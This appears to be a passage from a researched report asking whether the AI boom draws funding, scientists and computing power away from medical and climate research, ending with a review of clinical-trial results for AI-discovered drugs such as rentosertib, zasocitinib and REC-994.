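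The illustration exaggerates the long-run loss. Under the old system, three-quarters of next year's $2 million is already promised to earlier grants, so NIH can start only one new four-year grant a year. It can also start one a year if it pays for each grant in full upfront. The number of new grants falls during the changeover, when NIH has to pay the remaining instalments on old grants and the full cost of new ones out of the same budget.

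The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) concludes that the payment rule "likely contributed" to the drop in awards, and NIH's leaders have acknowledged this. Applications also rose by 13 per cent, which would have lowered the success rate from 19 to about 17 per cent even if NIH had made as many awards as in 2024. The extra applications therefore explain roughly a third of the drop in the success rate, and the smaller number of awards explains the rest.

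Later figures support the idea of a temporary squeeze. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) represents medical schools that depend on NIH, so it has reason to publicise a decline. Its *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) finds that new and competing grants, which scientists must win against other applicants, fell by 19 per cent in 2025. In 2026 they recovered to 15,680, only 2 per cent below 2024. By then, Congress had barred NIH from spending more on upfront payments than it had in 2025.

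The total number of grants, including yearly renewals, fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 and then 56,600. Part of the decline is bookkeeping, because a grant that NIH has paid in full needs no renewal the following year.

Scientists also had funding problems unrelated to AI. The administration terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million unspent, though it later reinstated many others it had stopped. In early summer 2025, awards were about 20 per cent behind the previous year's, and NIH relied on upfront payments partly to spend its budget before the September deadline. A government shutdown then delayed the next year's grants.

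AI could still be displacing other medical research inside NIH. The agency's August 2025 strategy gives priority to AI along with chronic disease, and its institutes now weigh those priorities against reviewers' scores instead of relying on a cut-off score. With a fixed budget, any AI project they favour displaces something else. Counting grants cannot detect this, because a cancer grant counts the same whether or not it uses AI. Researchers would have to compare what NIH funded, topic by topic, before and after the change.

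### The European Union

Europe has made a similar choice to the United States, but without the hostility to climate research. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, has about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. In October 2025 the European Commission set a goal of doubling the programme's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year. Governments had already fixed the total, so the increase has to come from other subjects.

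On average the programme spends about €13 billion a year. An extra €1.5 billion for AI would cut funding for everything else by roughly an eighth. But some projects, such as using AI to design batteries, could count as both AI and clean energy, and the more such projects there are, the less energy or medicine would lose. The programme has also lost money to priorities outside research. In 2024 EU governments took €2.1 billion out of Horizon Europe to make room for those priorities, including aid to Ukraine.

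### Donors who have turned to AI

Foundations can spend more in one year by drawing down their savings, so their budgets are less rigid than a government agency's. Their choices are still easy to see, because a few people make them and usually announce their reasons.

Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, founded the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015 to support science, education and other causes. In November 2025 they said that most of their giving would go to Biohub, their network of biology institutes, which would build AI models of cells and proteins. They had spent $4 billion on basic science over ten years. They planned to double that over the next ten and to expand Biohub's computing to 10,000 AI chips by 2028.

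The complaint that AI takes money from medical research fits Chan and Zuckerberg's giving poorly. They had already been withdrawing from education and social causes, so schools have more reason than hospitals to say that AI took their money. Within biology, though, money spent on chips can't be spent on microscopes or outside laboratories. Biohub, their research organization, argues that models trained on enough data about cells could help researchers everywhere, as AlphaFold did for proteins. But no collection of cell data is as complete as the Protein Data Bank, so Biohub will also need to pay for many experiments.

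The OpenAI Foundation's money exists only because of the AI boom. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation, which controls the company, received a stake then worth about $130 billion. It pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, but set no deadline and did not say how much each would get. Spread evenly over ten years, the full sum would be $2.5 billion a year, about a twentieth of NIH's budget. This money would add to medical research instead of displacing it, but the foundation would have less to give if AI companies lost most of their value.

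### Malaria nets or AI safety

The sharpest argument about charity concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with each dollar. It became known for recommending cheap, well-tested health measures in poor countries, especially nets that protect sleeping children from malaria. Many of its leading figures now think reducing the danger from advanced AI matters more. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity that gives career advice, said it would focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

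Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the movement's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that favours malaria prevention. It then planned to give them about $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety.

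Some of the money cut from GiveWell's programmes may have gone to AI safety, but probably not most of it. Open Philanthropy had planned to give the programmes $500 million in 2022 and lowered the sum because a fall in share prices had shrunk its funds. It also kept making other health grants, including for vaccine research, and $40 million is far too little to account for a fall of $250 million a year.

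Defenders of the shift say that an extra dollar does more good in AI safety because few other donors or governments fund it, and that a catastrophe would kill far more people than malaria does. Anyone who shares Bostrom's earlier view that future generations count will find even a tiny reduction in that risk worth a great deal. Opponents answer that randomised trials have shown that nets save children's lives, at a few thousand dollars each, whereas no one can measure whether a safety grant has lowered the risk. A donor who is wrong about nets finds out within a few years, but one who is wrong about AI safety may never know, even though children will have died for lack of the nets that the money could have bought.

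Both sides are arguing about safety research, which is a tiny part of AI spending. A donor who decides against funding it does not free any data-centre money for malaria. Governments also matter far more here than this one movement does. The American government's malaria programme had nearly $800 million in 2024, and the administration disrupted it the next year by dismantling the US aid agency.

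AI may also create more donors than it diverts. Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay on AI's risks that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which is very large since the company's listing. If they keep the pledge and give the money to malaria programmes, global health could gain far more than it lost when Open Philanthropy cut its grants. However, they have spent their careers worrying about AI and may well spend the money on that instead.

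## Scientists and computing power

Even if Anthropic's co-founders gave their billions to medicine, laboratories would still have to find scientists and computers. Both are scarcer than money, at least in the short run, so AI companies could in principle harm medicine more by hiring its scientists and outbidding it for chips than by attracting its investors.

### How long it takes to replace a scientist

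A research biologist usually spends about four years on a first degree and five or six on a doctorate. In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues followed the careers of 2.3 million scientists and estimated that newcomers who don't use AI take 8.7 years on average to lead a research project.

Higher pay cannot shorten the time it takes to train researchers by much. If AI companies doubled their offers today, the students who changed their plans would finish their doctorates in the mid-2030s. Until then, the companies can hire only people who already have the skills, from universities, rival companies and neighbouring sciences.

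The supply of AI specialists responds faster at lower levels of qualification. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of master's graduates in AI-related software subjects in the United States rose by 82 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while the number of new AI PhDs taking jobs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent, to 442.

Losing a scientist also has longer-lasting effects than losing a chip. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that a researcher trained in their twenties may still be making discoveries and teaching thirty years later, while AI hardware is obsolete in three to five years. When a biologist leaves for good, the field also loses the training they would have given future students.

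### Who has left the universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Pay is one obvious reason. After adjusting for inflation, earnings of the best-paid 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. Earnings of the best-paid 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period.

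Those figures end before ChatGPT's release. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, enough for about 125 medical research grants of $500,000. But the offer doesn't measure what science lost, because the researcher had co-founded a company that trained AI agents to use computers and would probably have kept working on AI anyway.

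Many of the recent moves are between AI companies. Fortune (2026) describes elite researchers moving quickly between rival laboratories, with Google DeepMind losing people to OpenAI and Anthropic. When AI companies bid for each other's staff, they raise researchers' pay without taking anyone from a hospital.

Professors are also leaving universities for AI companies. *The Atlantic* counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 cites a report by *The Information* that computer science professors left top American universities faster in 2026, mainly for the computing power companies could offer. Joey Gonzalez, who teaches at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there.

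The figures for new graduates look better for universities. Stanford HAI reports that 280 new AI PhDs went into industry and 79 into academia in 2022, compared with 288 and 145 in 2024. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain, and for new graduates it does. But the figures don't cover established professors, and universities may have hired some of these graduates to replace people who left.

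When researchers do move to industry, they publish less. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who moved permanently published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 per cent more patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) examines 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Five years after joining one of six big technology companies, researchers were publishing 57 per cent less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers go unwritten each year as a result. They treat this estimate cautiously because some researchers may have published unusually heavily just before moving to get hired.

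Nearly all of those missing papers are about computing. Medicine could still suffer indirectly, because biologists borrow methods that computer scientists publish. AlphaFold's developers, for example, adapted a training technique from language research.

### How many left biology or climate science

There are no good data on how many people AI companies have hired away from biology, medicine or climate science. The two large studies cannot be used to estimate this number because of how they selected people. Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers only if they had published more in AI and closely related topics than in any other field. Miserocchi and colleagues included only authors at computer science conferences. A biochemist who joined OpenAI after ten years of publishing on enzymes would appear in neither study.

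Most of the people in these studies would probably never have worked on cancer or coral reefs. Their alternative was a job in a computer science department or at a different technology company. Some would have built tools for biologists, but nobody has measured how many.

There is some evidence that researchers are moving into AI from other sciences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of how authors change topics, lists molecular biology and statistical physics among the fields that steadily supply researchers to AI. However, a molecular biologist who starts publishing on AI may be using it to study proteins, which takes little away from biology. Semafor reports that AI companies want neuroscientists to help them make models more efficient and work out why models behave as they do. A neuroscientist who takes such a job may well have left medicine,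 though not all neuroscientists work on disease.

If half of the 80 professors had been life scientists, that would be 40 people, while NIH gave its standard grant to 5,885 researchers in 2025 alone. Half is surely too high, since the companies also hire mathematicians, physicists and economists. The real number of departures is larger than 80, because the count is a minimum and leaves out students and postdocs, but it would have to be many times larger to have a noticeable effect on medical research as a whole.

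A few people may have an outsized effect, and the AlphaFold team is the best example. 爱范儿 reports that the *Financial Times* found Google had reassigned most of the original authors within a year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, worked for a time on a team improving AI's ability to write code. In June 2026 he left for Anthropic, a move that *The AI talent war just escalated* (Lacsina, 2026) treats as part of the contest between laboratories.

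This is decent but incomplete evidence for Dubach's complaint that people who could build scientific tools are working on general-purpose products. Other members of the team later worked on enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, or joined Isomorphic Labs. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google's work on AI for science, says the team has widened its scope without changing direction. Jumper's new employer has drug programmes, so he may still be working in biology.

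### Other reasons to leave medical research

Young biomedical scientists have had stronger reasons to leave academia than AI salaries. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs shortly after the American government began freezing and cancelling grants in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. These are intentions and memories, and people often stay in jobs they talk of leaving, but the timing suggests that the cuts caused the drop.

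Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* reports that more than 10,000 people with STEM PhDs had lost or left their jobs by early 2026 because of cuts to the federal workforce. That is about 35 times the number of new AI PhDs who joined companies in 2024.

Drug companies also have fewer jobs to offer. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to the industry, counts 42,700 biopharma layoffs in 2025, but says companies often needed six to nine months to find specialists who understood AI. If both figures are right, biologists in general are not scarce at the moment, and an AI company that hires one may be employing someone who needed work. People who understand both biology and AI are scarce. AI companies want them too, so the competition probably harms scientific AI more than the rest of medicine.

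### AI researchers who move into biology

Some researchers have moved from AI into medicine. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues in 2026 to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research and whose goals include better medicines. Without the AI boom, people like Dean probably would not have worked on medicine, so their move adds talent to the field.

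Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, doubts that these AI leaders will achieve much in the field. He argues that engineers solve for unknowns within a framework they understand, whereas in biology much of the framework is missing. On that view, ten famous computer scientists are a poor substitute for ten experienced pharmacologists. The objection is weaker if the computer scientists work alongside pharmacologists, as they do at most drug companies.

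In a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), better AI raises scientific output more when a larger share of scientists are experts in using it. If this is right, AI researchers who move into biology make every later improvement in AI more useful there, and those who leave make it less useful. The model does not estimate how many researchers move in either direction.

### What university scientists can compute with

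Companies own the most advanced AI computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI) at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget to rent cloud computers. Even AlphaFold's small training run used 64 of Google's own chips.

Governments offer scientists some computing power. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computers, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. If all of that went on chips, at the $40 million per megawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, it would buy less than one megawatt of AI computing, compared with 140 megawatts at a typical commercial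 campus.

The most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national systems from 2014 to 2023, so a botanist at a small college may lack computing power even when the country has enough.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of the world's AI computing that goes to science. Companies do not report scientific use separately, and the boundary is unclear, since a chemist who asks a chatbot to write analysis software is using a commercial product for research. Drug companies' own machines give some idea of the scale. IntuitionLabs says that Genentech, part of Roche, has more than 3,500 GPUs, the most that any drug company has publicly disclosed. Eli Lilly and the chip maker Nvidia are jointly spending up to $1 billion over five years on an AI laboratory. That averages at most $200 million a year, less than 4 per cent of the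 $5.6 billion cost of the computing equipment in one typical AI campus.

Academics already had far less computing power than technology companies before ChatGPT, and much of today's capacity exists only because companies expected to profit from it, so the AI boom did not necessarily take chips from science. It may have raised the price of a university's next GPU while also giving the university cloud access to machines that nobody would otherwise have built.

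### The memory-chip shortage

Memory chips are a clearer case of displacement. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers that make more of it have less factory capacity for the ordinary memory used in laptops and cars. Krugman writes that demand from AI has sharply raised memory prices, hurting carmakers and computer companies, among others.

Laboratories buy the same chips as AI companies. Researchers who assemble genomes or process images from electron microscopes need computers with a lot of memory. If memory makes up a fifth of the price of such a computer and the price of memory doubles, the computer costs 20 per cent more, and a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy about one-sixth fewer. This can happen even if investment in biology does not fall. The damage should fade as manufacturers build new factories, but nobody has yet measured how much research the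 shortage has delayed.

### When AI saves computing and when it uses more

Scientists who adopt AI may need more or less computing power, depending on the method it replaces. Manso, Fu and Thompson tested this in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (September 2026), using 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. The papers contained 2,507 comparisons of AI with another method on the same task, across 27 disciplines.

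Manso and colleagues divided the older methods into two groups. Traditional statistics, such as logistic regression, finds patterns in data without a neural network. Scientific computing simulates a system from known laws, as a conventional weather model does. For each comparison, they recorded whether AI gave better results and whether it cost more to run.

| Result of using AI | Compared with traditional statistics | Compared with scientific computing | All comparisons |
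|---|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% | 21.1% |
| Better but costlier | 59.6% | 6.7% | 45.6% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% | 13.9% |
| Worse and costlier | 23.6% | 7.4% | 19.3% |

The finding that AI did better but used more computing power in about 60 per cent of cases therefore applies only to comparisons with traditional statistics. On average, AI improved those results by 23 per cent and used ten times as much computing power. In nearly a quarter of cases, it used more computing power and gave a worse answer. Compared with simulations, AI used about 614 times less computing power on average. In one comparison, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational waves about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but its average error was 22 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the standard method.

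Medicine relies mostly on statistics, so a medical statistician who adopts AI will usually need more chips, while a climate scientist who replaces part of a simulation with AI may free a supercomputer for other work. In the life sciences AI was both better and cheaper in only 8 per cent of comparisons, against 38 per cent in earth and space sciences, which include weather and climate. The extra cost of using AI in place of statistics is often trivial, though. Simulations cost about 3,300 times as much as traditional statistics, so a statistical analysis that becomes ten times as expensive still costs far less than a simulation.

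Only about half of the comparisons gave numerical costs. Researchers often publish comparisons to promote a new method, so the comparisons probably make AI look better than it is. The study also leaves out chatbots and agents that help scientists read, write and plan experiments, which are now a large part of how scientists use AI.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

AI can also divert researchers who stay at universities, by drawing them towards questions suited to AI. Hao and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

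Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists may still be quicker to adopt AI.

To measure the range of topics, they placed each paper on a kind of map with 768 dimensions, on which papers about similar subjects lie close together. They took equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. A single odd paper can change this measure a lot, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated. Papers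 citing the same AI work were 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another, which suggests scientists were working separately on the same popular problems.

The availability of data seems to be the main reason. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or original impact, but was much more common where data were plentiful. AI may therefore draw biologists towards well-studied proteins and away from rare diseases with few recorded patients. Concentration also has benefits, since several teams working on the same problem can check one another's results and may solve it sooner.

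Hao and colleagues say that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, but they are so few that adding them to the rest can hardly make the whole range smaller. The whole range would shrink only if researchers abandoned other topics to write AI papers, and the study does not examine what the same people would have studied without AI. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their method also misses scientists who use AI without mentioning it, and most of the evidence predates modern chatbots.

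They also found that teams using AI had an average of two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other teams. Computational projects may need fewer people. But if laboratories respond to AI by taking on fewer students, as Jeannot fears, they will produce more papers now and train fewer of the people who could lead medical research in the 2040s.

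## How AI-discovered drugs have done in clinical trials

Scientists who use AI publish more papers, but clinical trials give more direct evidence of whether AI helps patients. Companies have put more than a hundred AI-discovered drugs into human trials. About 60 have finished Phase 1, and roughly ten have finished Phase 2.

### What AI does in drug discovery

Drug developers use AI to choose a target, design a molecule or predict how a molecule will behave. To choose a target, a program compares measurements from sick and healthy tissue, such as which genes are active, and looks for a protein that seems to drive the disease. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review, Insilico Medicine did this with data from patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The software identified TNIK, a protein that cancer researchers already knew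 but that had no established link to fibrosis.

To design a molecule, Insilico used one neural network to propose chemical structures and another to assess whether they looked like plausible drugs. A scoring step rewarded the proposals with the best predicted properties, so that later proposals improved. Chemists still had to make and test the most promising molecules.

An early demonstration used this approach against another protein, DDR1. A few of the proposed compounds worked in cells, and one behaved well in mice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) reports criticisms that the work relied heavily on existing knowledge of molecules that block DDR1, and that its widely quoted timeline left out the time needed to build the model.

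Researchers trained a neural network to predict which molecules kill bacteria, then ran it on large collections of existing compounds. It identified halicin, which is chemically unlike other antibiotics and cured infections in mice. Halicin has not become a medicine, but its discovery shows that a model can find a useful molecule that chemists had overlooked.

Companies mostly advertise speed. Insilico took about 18 months to get from target to optimised molecule, compared with a typical four to five years. Such figures usually count from the start of a project, so they leave out the years spent building the software. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis in which the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial.

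### Why people dispute the label

AI can do any or all of these jobs. Stańczak and Niazi point out that people apply the label both to drugs that AI designed from scratch and to drugs for which a program merely filtered candidates late in the process. The FDA does not record whether a company used AI, so each count depends on the rules the counter chooses. IntuitionLabs, for example, counts a drug if the company officially credits AI with much of the work.

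Companies have reasons to credit AI generously for their drugs, since investors have favoured AI start-ups, and outsiders often can't check these claims. When CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues chemical substances, tried to measure how new the first three AI-designed drugs in human trials were, it had to work from patent filings and an investor prospectus because the exact structures had not been published.

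Under a loose definition, a company might well describe a cancer drug similar to sotorasib as AI-discovered today. For decades chemists could not find a place on the protein KRAS where a drug could attach. Laboratory work on the protein's structure revealed a hidden pocket, which led to sotorasib, a lung-cancer drug. Machine-learning programs can now find that pocket too, but researchers tested them on KRAS after chemists had discovered the pocket. Stańczak and Niazi therefore credit the breakthrough to structural biology and conventional computation.

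### The first systematic count

The most quoted figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* They searched the development programmes of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney-disease research, explains that their definition was broad, covering vaccines, biological drugs, old drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and any drug aimed at a target that AI had found. About half of the trials were for cancer.

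Only 24 of the 75 had completed Phase 1, and 21 of them had succeeded. Ten had Phase 2 results, and four of those had succeeded. The table compares these figures with three estimates of how often drugs usually succeed. Reports of the study, such as Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024), use the historical range for comparison. The FDA's general figures come from the *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a list of AI drugs in trials on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. The cancer figures are derived from failure rates in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026).

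| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 68–97% | 12–74% |
| Historical range for all drugs | 40–65% | about 40% |
| FDA's general figure | about 70% | about 33% |
| Cancer drugs, 2017–2025 | 35% | 21% |

The intervals matter because luck can shift the observed success rate when so few drugs have been tested. A 95 per cent interval contains the underlying success rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the true Phase 1 rate were 68 per cent, 21 or more of the 24 drugs would succeed only about one time in 40, and if it were 97 per cent, 21 or fewer would succeed about as rarely.

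For Phase 1, the interval lies just above the historical range. Drugs with a true success rate of 65 per cent would do as well as these 24 did only about once in 75 tries, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the FDA's figure of 70 per cent falls inside the interval, so AI-discovered drugs may be no better than ordinary ones by that benchmark, although a result this good would still be unusual. The cancer figure suggests a much bigger advantage, and it is partly relevant because so many of the AI drugs were for cancer.

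The Phase 2 results cover only ten drugs, and the interval is so wide that AI-discovered drugs could succeed nearly twice as often as ordinary drugs, or less than a third as often. The sample is too small to show that AI makes no difference, although people often summarise the study as showing that AI helps in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2.

Stańczak and Niazi give a sensible explanation for the apparent pattern. Software can learn from many earlier molecules what makes a new one safe, which helps in Phase 1, but success in Phase 2 depends on the biology of the disease. If they are right, current AI helps researchers design better molecules but does little to help them decide what those molecules should do. The figures also fit several other explanations.

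### Which drugs were in the count

The intervals account for chance but not for how drugs entered the sample. Companies choose what to disclose and announce successes more readily than failures. Jayatunga and colleagues work for BCG, a consulting firm that advises drug companies, but they published their counts and warned that the sample was small.

The choice of target may matter more. Singhera and colleagues cite an argument by Bender and co-authors that most AI-derived drugs address well-understood biology with familiar chemistry. If an earlier drug blocked a protein without harming patients, a new drug that blocks the same protein will probably pass Phase 1 whether or not AI designed it. Jayatunga and colleagues compared AI-discovered drugs with industry averages, but a fair test would compare them with other drugs aimed at the same targets.

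A familiar target should also help in Phase 2, because earlier drugs have often shown that acting on it benefits patients. If AI companies picked the easier targets, a success rate of only 40 per cent would be rather disappointing.

The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. Many Phase 2 trials mainly test safety, with benefit as a secondary question, so a drug can meet its trial's main goal without showing that it works. In Phase 1, a drug may prove safe and still go no further.

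### What newer counts add

IntuitionLabs cites the best update, an analysis that researchers presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026. They counted 117 drugs from 63 companies in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. IntuitionLabs doesn't report how many succeeded, so these figures can't be used to recalculate the success rates.

The new count has more than twice as many Phase 1 completions as the old one but fewer Phase 2 completions, even though it came two years later. The two teams evidently used different rules for which drugs or trials to include. Other trackers, using their own definitions, list more than 170 AI-designed programmes in trials.

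Researchers are still far from knowing with confidence how often AI-discovered drugs succeed in Phase 2. By a standard statistical calculation, they would need results from about 190 drugs to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent.

Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, conclude that AI has sped up early research without clearly improving late-stage success, which is a fair summary given how few late-stage results there are. They also put the chance of approval for AI-assisted drugs at 8 to 12 per cent, about the same as for other drugs, but too few AI-discovered drugs have gone through the whole process for anyone to have measured that yet.

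### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug against TNIK, rentosertib, is the best test so far of the stronger claim for AI, because software suggested both the target and the molecule. *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the trial on a Springer Nature site, presents it as the first such drug to show promising results in Phase 2a, a small early version of Phase 2.

The trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China for 12 weeks, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. It had three dose groups of 18 people and a placebo group of 17. Its main goal was to measure safety. Fifteen of the 18 patients on the highest dose had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 12 of the 17 on placebo. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

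The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It normally declines as the disease progresses, and existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3. *Redefining drug discovery* describes the effect as dose-dependent, which makes it a little less likely to be due to chance.

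Even so, the groups were very small. The trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for placebo. These figures imply a difference between the groups of about 119 millilitres, with an interval of roughly −11 to 248. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the drug has no effect on lung capacity. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients live with for years.

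Xu and colleagues seem to agree. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes their call for longer trials in a larger, more varied group of patients from around the world. They also warn in their paper that AI-discovered drugs have so far failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

Phase 3 began in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. About 320 patients will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, long enough to see whether the gain lasts. The trial meets the request for a larger group but not for a worldwide one, because all 47 centres are in China. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

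### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

The AI-linked drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, a common and sometimes severe disease that causes scaly patches of skin. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it. In Takeda's two completed Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. The FDA accepted the application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

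These results are much stronger than rentosertib's because they come from large trials designed to measure benefit, but the case for crediting AI is much weaker. Nimbus combined physics-based simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Peter Tummino, who runs research and development at Nimbus, has declined to call the compound the first approved AI drug, noting that it dates from 2020.

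Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, which was already a known target. Deucravacitinib, another pill that blocks TYK2, has been on the American market since 2022, and about half of the patients in its trials reached clear or almost clear skin. Zasocitinib may well be a better drug of the same type, though comparing separate trials is unreliable. Since patients with psoriasis already had deucravacitinib, the relevant gain for the question of delay is any improvement over that drug, not the whole difference from placebo.

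GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate Biomedicines, also has a familiar target. It blocks the protein TSLP, as does tezepelumab, which has been on sale since 2021 and is usually taken every four weeks. Generate says it used AI to make GB-0895 bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that one injection might work for six months. Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, should report in late 2028 or early 2029. Fewer injections would be more convenient, and would perhaps improve health if patients who now miss doses stay protected.

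Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 and rentosertib entered Phase 1 in 2021, before ChatGPT and the current boom in data centres. Their success would show that modest AI tools can help make medicines, but it would not justify what companies have spent on AI since. Drugs that benefited from the larger models of 2025 and 2026 have barely reached trials. Isomorphic Labs, for example, first expected to begin trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026.

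### Drugs that companies dropped

DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The British company Exscientia developed it with the Japanese company now called Sumitomo Pharma. The companies said in January 2020 that the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Two years later, the project had ended. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, says DSP-1181 had a favourable safety record in Phase 1.

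The review adds that companies often drop drugs because of competition, strategy or doubts about their benefit rather than a fault in the molecule. That may be true here, but patients gained nothing from the three and a half years saved.

REC-994, from the American company Recursion, got further. Recursion uses software to examine images of cells and look for compounds that make diseased cells appear healthier. Its Phase 2 trial of REC-994 had 62 patients with cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed. The trial had three groups, and its main goal was safety. Half of the patients on the high dose had smaller clusters afterwards, compared with 28 per cent on placebo.

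With about 20 people in each group, a difference of that size can easily arise by chance. Longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. For several months REC-994 had looked much as rentosertib does now, with an acceptable safety record and a hopeful secondary result in a small trial. Rentosertib may still succeed, but the REC-994 result is a reason to wait for Phase 3 before counting any patients as helped.

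Verge Genomics, also American, used AI to search data from patients' nervous tissue for a drug target in ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The resulting drug, VRG50635, missed its main efficacy goal in a small early trial. The company had hoped the drug would lower neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood, but the level rose. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. Verge has since moved from developing its own drugs to partnerships built around its software.

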